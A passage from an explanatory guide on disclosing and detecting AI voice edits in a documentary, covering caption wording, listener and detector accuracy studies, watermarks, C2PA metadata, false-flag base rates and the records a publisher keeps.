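One reader suggested a gentler version, in which AI voices speak with less expression than people do. This has some appeal for edit D, because a plain reading implies less about how the writer felt. But a viewer may still hear a flat delivery as despair, so it can support a label but not replace one.

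### Labels for the six edits

A caption has to stay up long enough for viewers to notice and read it. The durations below allow about a third of a second per word, as subtitles usually do, plus the second or two viewers need to notice the caption.

| Edit | Wording | Place and duration |
|---|---|---|
| A: noise removal | None | An entry in the cue sheet |
| B: phrase in own narration | "One phrase of the narration is synthetic speech in the narrator's own voice." | End credits, 6 seconds, and the description |
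| C: "fifteen" to "fifty" | "'Fifty' is AI-generated. [Name] said 'fifteen'." | Lower middle of the picture, for the whole sentence and at least 4 seconds |
| D: dead person's letter | Spoken: "[Name] wrote this letter but never recorded it. You will hear an AI copy of [Name]'s voice." On screen: "AI voice. [Name]'s own words." | Narrator, about 7 seconds before the letter; caption for the whole reading, about two minutes |
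| E: Spanish dub | "Narración traducida. Voz de [nombre] generada con IA." ("Translated narration. [Name]'s voice generated with AI.") | Lower middle, first 5 seconds of narration, then the end credits and the Spanish description |
| F: stock voice | "[Writer], [year]. AI voice." | Beside each quotation, for as long as it lasts |

Edit A needs no label because the interviewee said every word, in that way, on that occasion, and a label could do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that a real confession was a deepfake, the share who believed it because of the video fell from 90 to 66 percent in one experiment and from 83 to 79 percent in another. "AI-enhanced audio" is a much milder notice, but it can make viewers doubt a true answer in the same way, and it gives them no useful information. Edit A should be labeled only if the noise itself matters in the interview or the platform requires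 a declaration.

B goes in the credits because viewers lose nothing by learning of it late. If the narration were a voice diary, the notice would have to appear when the edited audio plays.

The label for C is honest but slightly absurd, because it has to include both numbers. Viewers read the figure the filmmaker wanted to hide while they hear its replacement. A caption over the original answer, such as "The correct figure is fifty" with its source, is still the better choice.

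D gets two notices, one for listeners and one for clips. If the filmmaker has shortened the letter, the caption should read "extracts from [Name]'s letter" instead of "own words".

A clip from the middle of E would have no notice. That seems acceptable, because people recognise a dub and little usually depends on it. A filmmaker who disagrees can keep the words "Voz IA" on screen throughout. The label has to be in Spanish, where the usual abbreviation for AI is IA.

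The label for F adds only two words to the writer's name, which a documentary normally shows beside a quotation anyway. Those words make every clip of a quotation self-explanatory.

For release in the EU, the film also needs the icon at the start. Beside it, the filmmaker can put a sentence that identifies the scenes, such as "AI voices read the letter and the quotations", and keep it on screen for 5 seconds. The dub would need its own sentence, and so would C if the filmmaker kept it.

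A filmmaker can run a small trial to check whether these particular labels work, since the experiments can't show that. The filmmaker can play the letter scene to a few people who know nothing about the film, some with the sound off and some with the picture off, and then ask them what was real. If anyone says that the photographs were fake, or that the writer recorded the letter, the wording needs more work.

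## Checking afterwards what was edited

Suppose the filmmaker keeps the synthetic "fifty" in edit C and tells nobody. A viewer who doubts the figure could listen again closely, run the clip through a detector, look for a mark that the software left in the sound or the file, or ask for the original interview. Only the original interview is likely to show for certain what the speaker said. The other methods work much better on a long synthetic reading, such as the letter in edit D, than on half a second of speech.

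### What listeners can hear

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs. They played single clips, half of them real, to 300 listeners and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners mistook nearly four in ten clones for real people, and about a third of the real people for AI. Another 304 people heard two clips at a time and judged whether the same person was speaking. The typical participant said yes for 83 percent of the pairs that matched a real speaker with their clone, but for 11 percent of the pairs that matched two different people with similar voices.

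Clones are harder to recognise than voices that software invents. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) had 50 British listeners judge 40 human voices and their clones, and found no reliable difference in how often listeners called each kind human. A second group of 50 heard the same human recordings alongside invented voices and was much better at telling them apart. By this measure, a stock voice that copies nobody, as edit F might use, is more likely to be recognised as synthetic than the clone in D. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and hesitations from every clip, so their listeners lacked some cues that an ordinary interview provides.

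In the largest recent study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) compared results from an online game with 1,768 players with those from a 2021 version. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings, the outcome Rini worried about most. Some of the real clips come from newer collections, so part of the fall may be due to the clips rather than the listeners.

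| Study | Listeners | Right about real voices | Right about synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67.4% | 60.8% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 62% | 42% |
| Lavan and colleagues, invented voices | 50 | 81% | 59% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 64.1% | 71.2% |

Guessing would give 50 percent in both columns. Results vary with the clips. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, June 2026) found that listeners did better than chance, while *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports accuracy below chance on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. Practice helps a little at most. Players in the online game learned the right answer after every clip, but their accuracy rose only from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent after fifteen. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural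 Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not improve their judgments.

The fakes in these studies were entirely synthetic, and the people asked to tell real voices from artificial ones knew that some were fake. Edited speech gives listeners fewer clues. In *Detecting the Undetectable* (2025), 17 listeners rated 60 clips for signs of partial editing, and they found it harder to notice words that software had generated to fit the surrounding speech than words cut and pasted in. Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners missed most of the synthetic speech in mixed clips even though they were searching for it, which an ordinary viewer of edit C isn't doing. The person most likely to notice the change is the interviewee, who may remember saying "fifteen".

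### How a detector finds a changed word

Researchers train detectors on recordings in which they know exactly which parts are synthetic. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) introduced one of the first such collections, PartialSpoof. Detectors at the time were trained on clips that were either entirely real or entirely fake, and they were much less reliable on clips that mixed the two. To make the mixed clips, the researchers paired a real sentence with a fully synthetic one and swapped short segments between them at random, as described in *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (2022).

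Random swaps don't resemble what an editor does, so Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PartialEdit*, had a language model change one word in each of thousands of real sentences while keeping the grammar intact. Four speech-editing systems, including VoiceCraft, then generated the new words, and the researchers pasted each one into the original recording. They kept 43,358 clips from each system. The edits in the two publicly released sets last 0.71 seconds on average, according to *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026).

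To locate an edit, a detector divides the sound into frames, usually 20 milliseconds long. A large neural network already trained on real speech turns each frame into a list of numbers describing the sound and its context. A second, smaller network uses those numbers to score how likely the frame is to be synthetic. The software then joins neighbouring frames that score above a threshold into one suspected edit. The word "fifty" in C lasts about 25 frames.

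Lowering the detector's threshold catches more edits but also flags more genuine speech. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic frames the detector misses equals the share of real frames it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50 percent.

Detectors that label audio frame by frame can give only one label to a frame containing both real and synthetic speech. In *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by predicting the start and end times of the edit directly. On the PartialSpoof dataset, their detector found about 94 percent of the synthetic segments and placed their start and end times within 10 milliseconds on average. A version that scored frames instead found 79 percent of the segments.

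PartialEdit's answer key also contained errors. A comparison of VoiceCraft's clips with the original recordings showed that the listed start time was right in 92 percent of the files, but the listed end time was right in only 37 percent. Correcting the times and retraining two detectors reduced the frame error from more than 7 percent to about 1 percent or less. Detectors can therefore locate familiar edits in clean recordings very accurately.

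Deletions are harder to locate than replacements. In *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) report an error rate of 2.1 percent for replaced words and 4.8 percent for deleted ones. A deletion leaves no synthetic word to find, only a little regenerated sound around the join. Removing "not" from a sentence, the old example of a harmful cut, is therefore among the harder edits to locate.

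### Unfamiliar software, noise and compression

New editing software comes out every few months, and detectors do far worse on edits made with software that wasn't covered in their training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on PartialSpoof and tested how well it identified edited clips, its error rate was 2.6 percent on PartialSpoof and 23.7 percent on PartialEdit.

In *SPADE*, Tseng, Fursule and colleagues (2026) tested the problem with five speech systems. A detector trained on edits from all five had a frame error of 4.6 percent on F5-TTS edits. When they left F5-TTS out of the training, that error rose to 37.7 percent. VoiceCraft edits were difficult to detect even when the training included them, with an error of 17.1 percent, which rose to 22.3 percent when it didn't. On the corrected PartialEdit clips, the error for VoiceCraft edits was about 1 percent or less. Much of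 the gap may arise because PartialEdit consists of read sentences, while SPADE's English recordings include spontaneous speech, which is closer to a documentary interview.

Detectors lose less accuracy on an unfamiliar language than on unfamiliar editing software. Tseng and colleagues trained a detector on English edits, and its error on Spanish edits by the same system was only 0.6 percent, though its error was higher on Japanese and Chinese. Background noise reduces accuracy more. When they added noise with a hundredth of the speech's power, the error on edits by a newer version of VoiceCraft rose from 0.7 percent to 18.6 percent. Simulated room echo raised it to 29.3 percent. Many documentary interviews contain both noise and echo, and often music as well.

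Every export and upload compresses the audio. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that compression makes detectors perform worse even when the audio still sounds good to people, because detectors rely on details that compression disturbs. In *Multi-Task Transformer for Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection via Formant Modeling* (2026), every format tested reduced a detector's accuracy, and MP3 reduced it most.

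The best commercial detectors have largely solved this problem for fully synthetic speech. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their company's detector on ten public datasets totalling 5.6 million clips. On one dataset, its accuracy stayed above 99.6 percent across 12 conditions, including MP3, phone calls and repeated compression. Clips from social media were harder to classify because they had also been processed by the platforms and often contained music or other edits. On YouTube clips, the detector caught 74 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of the genuine clips.

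Its success also depends heavily on how much of the clip is synthetic. It classifies each file as a whole, so it can miss a short edit surrounded by real speech. The first dataset in this table, LlamaPartialSpoof, contains longer rewritten phrases as well as completely synthetic clips.

| Synthetic share of the clip | Caught in LlamaPartialSpoof | Caught in PartialEdit |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97% | – |
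| Half or more | 95.1% | 92.8% |
| 25 to 50% | 65.2% | 62.6% |
| 10 to 25% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Under 10% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The documentary's edits fall at opposite ends of this table. Any clip from the letter in D is entirely synthetic. Edit B contains 1.7 seconds of generated sound, about a third of a five-second clip. The word "fifty" takes up a tenth of a five-second clip and less than a thousandth of the film, so a verdict on the whole film would be almost worthless. A checker who suspects that word should submit the shortest clip the detector accepts, preferably to a detector that scores individual frames.

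Detectors can also react to harmless processing. ARCAS 290M caught 31 percent of VoiceCraft's one-word edits when the rest of the recording was original, but all of them when the entire clip had passed through VoiceCraft's codec. Selvarajan and colleagues infer that the detector responds to traces of the codec throughout the file rather than to the edit. A noise-removal tool that regenerates sound could leave similar traces, so a detector might be more likely to flag edit A than edit C.

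### How many flagged videos are innocent?

A platform or broadcaster that scans every video can also get more false flags than correct ones, because most videos contain no hidden edit. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 videos, or 2 percent, have an undisclosed voice edit. A detector that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,800 will flag 190 videos correctly and 490 wrongly.

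innocent share of flagged videos = 490 ÷ (490 + 190) = 72 percent

Unedited videos outnumber edited ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on the unedited videos produces many false alarms. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time is therefore wrong about nearly three-quarters of the videos it flags.

The other rows in this table combine ARCAS 290M's measured false-alarm rate on YouTube clips, 1.1 percent, with three of its measured catch rates, one for YouTube fakes and two for short edits in PartialEdit. The combinations are only illustrative because the rates come from different datasets.

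| Detector and type of edit | Edited videos flagged | Innocent videos flagged | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 5% false alarms | 190 | 490 | 72% |
| Fakes like those on YouTube | 148 | 108 | 42% |
| Edits filling 10 to 25% of the clip | 49 | 108 | 69% |
| Edits filling under 10% of the clip | 5 | 108 | 96% |

In the last row, the detector also misses 195 of the 200 edits. Of the videos it passes, 1.97 percent contain an edit, compared with 2 percent of all the videos, so a pass is almost no evidence that a filmmaker accused of editing a video is innocent.

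The same detector is much more useful after a specific complaint. If half the videos people complain about contain an edit, a detector with a 5 percent error rate in each direction is wrong about only 5 percent of those it flags. It is therefore much better suited to deciding which complaints to investigate first than to removing videos on its result alone.

False alarms can also outnumber edited frames within a single film. Twelve minutes of sound contain 36,000 frames, so a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of them marks about 360 genuine frames, while the edited word "fifty" has only 25. Real edits form an unbroken run, which helps distinguish them from scattered errors, but false alarms also tend to cluster around noises such as a cough or a passing car.

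A correct detection result doesn't show that anyone did wrong, since a perfect detector would flag even the harmless correction in edit B. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially Edited Audio* that whether an edit is harmful depends on disclosure, consent and what people rely on the recording for, and a detector can't observe any of these in the sound.

### Watermarks that show where

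Voice software can make checking easier by marking its own output, as EU law now requires of most providers. Older audio watermarks treated a recording as a single unit, so a checker could easily miss a short synthetic passage in a long clip. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) introduced AudioSeal to solve this, using two neural networks trained together. One adds a faint signal to the speech, and the other gives each moment of the audio a score for whether the signal is present, so a checker can see which seconds are marked.

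*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) reports that AudioSeal keeps its watermark inaudible by placing it where louder sounds hide it, and that the watermark can carry a 16-bit message. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different messages, which is enough to identify a version of a model but not to record the original words or who approved the change.

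A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular system produced or processed that stretch of sound, but it doesn't show who typed the words or whether the speaker agreed. Finding none means little, since the software may not add one or the checker may have the wrong detector. For example, SSR-Speech puts its own watermark into the regions it edits, but the results in SPADE suggest that general-purpose detectors could not use it.

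Researchers have more recently tried to make the marks last longer or carry more information. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) distinguishes marks added after generation, which work with any voice software, from marks that influence which codec tokens a model generates. The second kind is part of the speech from the start, but a checker has to recover the tokens from the finished audio and may not get the same ones back.

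*Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* (2026) describes software that marks the genuine recording instead. It hides a highly compressed copy of the speech inside the recording, and any stretch that someone later changes no longer matches that copy. This would suit edit C very well, and would also reveal a "fifty" spliced in by hand. But it only works if the recording was marked before the edit, and hardly any interviews are marked.

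Watermarks usually survive compression better than information attached to the file, but normal production can weaken them. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) cites audits in which speech enhancement and neural codecs severely degraded watermarks. A filmmaker who wants to keep the watermark should check for it in the final export, after the sound mix, and not only in the clip from the voice software.

### What C2PA metadata proves

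C2PA metadata, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a signed statement attached to a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its basic unit, the manifest, as a set of claims about where the file came from, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved. A digital signature identifies who made the claims and ties them to the file. Adobe's software and some cameras can add a manifest.

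The signature doesn't establish that the content is authentic. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that the standard makes two security claims: a checker can detect changes to the manifest, and can detect changes to most, but not necessarily all, of the file. In edit C, a manifest could accurately record that an AI tool had edited the audio, but a viewer who read it still wouldn't know that the interviewee had said "fifteen".

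Metadata is also easy to lose by accident. Saving the film in another format can remove it, and most uploads do, so the copy viewers watch may have none even if the filmmaker's copy does. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests combining the two methods by putting a pointer to the manifest in a watermark, so that a checker can find the manifest after a platform has discarded it.

A file usually lacks a manifest for an innocent reason. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a missing manifest would be suspicious only if genuine recordings normally carried one, which they don't yet. MerkleSpeech is designed for short excerpts. It computes a fingerprint for each small piece of a recording and signs the fingerprints together, so that someone with only a clip can check whether its pieces belong to the original.

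### Why one word is harder to mark

A watermark is easier to detect in a whole narration than in one word, because the detector can combine evidence from more frames. The two-minute letter in D has about 6,000 frames of 20 milliseconds, 240 times as many as "fifty". If each frame gives an equally weak and independent hint, the strength of the combined evidence grows with the square root of the number of frames, so the letter gives about 15 times as strong a signal. The mark on "fifty" could be too weak to stand out even when the same mark on the letter is unmistakable. "Fifty" also has less room for a message, because all 16 bits have to fit into half a second.

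The edges of an edit are also hard to check, because editing software blends a new word into the speech on both sides, and the sound mix may then put music over it. Losing a tenth of a second at each end hardly matters for a whole letter read aloud, but it removes two-fifths of a half-second word.

Metadata is as strong for a short edit as for a long one, but it may be less informative. A general entry such as "edited with AI" would cover a changed figure, a repaired pause or a noise filter. To be useful for edit C, the entry would have to give the time, the old word and the new one.

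### The record a publisher should keep

Checking is simple when somebody has the original recording. When Xiao and colleagues corrected PartialEdit's labels for where clips had been edited, they slid each edited clip along its source and measured how closely the two waveforms matched. The untouched speech matched almost perfectly, while the edited part did not. This method needs no trained detector and works equally well on edits made with software nobody has seen before. If an editing system has regenerated the whole sentence, the waveforms will differ throughout, but anyone can still play both versions and hear a changed word, such as "fifteen" in one and "fifty" in the other.

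A publisher should therefore keep the original audio and enough information to explain each difference from it. For edit C, the record might look like this.

| What to keep | Entry for edit C |
|---|---|
| Original audio | The complete interview as it came from the recorder, with a hash |
| Edit log | The time in the film, "fifteen" changed to "fifty", how much sound the software regenerated, the date, the editor, the reason and the source for the figure |
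| Releases | The interview release, the separate agreement for this word and the written approval of the finished passage |
| Tool and version | The program, the model version, the settings and any watermark it adds |
| Published version | The exported film with its metadata, the wording of the label and the answers given to each platform |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different code, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the recording since the hash was computed. Because the match doesn't show when that was, the filmmaker can email the hash to the interviewee soon after the interview, which gives both of them a dated copy.

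The version matters because generation is partly random and companies update their models. Typing the same word a year later won't reproduce the same sound, so the log is the only way to know what made it. A checker can also use the log to choose which watermark detector to try.

The log should include edits that need no label. An entry for the noise removal in A takes a minute to write, and it is the best answer if a detector later flags the interview. If a documentary already has a cue sheet of its AI elements, as the Archival Producers Alliance recommends, that sheet needs only a few more columns to serve as the log.

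Keeping everything can conflict with what the filmmaker promised. The sample agreement for edit C, for example, requires the filmmaker to delete the voice samples and drafts. The filmmaker may keep the interview and the finished film, which are enough for the comparison, and the log can describe the deleted drafts without preserving the voice. The publisher should keep the record for at least as long as the film is available, since someone may complain years after the release.

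Edit D has no original recording to compare, so a scan of the complete letter takes its place. The scan shows that the writer wrote the words and whether the filmmaker left any out. If an actor guided the clone, the filmmaker should also keep the actor's recording, because it is the only evidence of where the tone came from.
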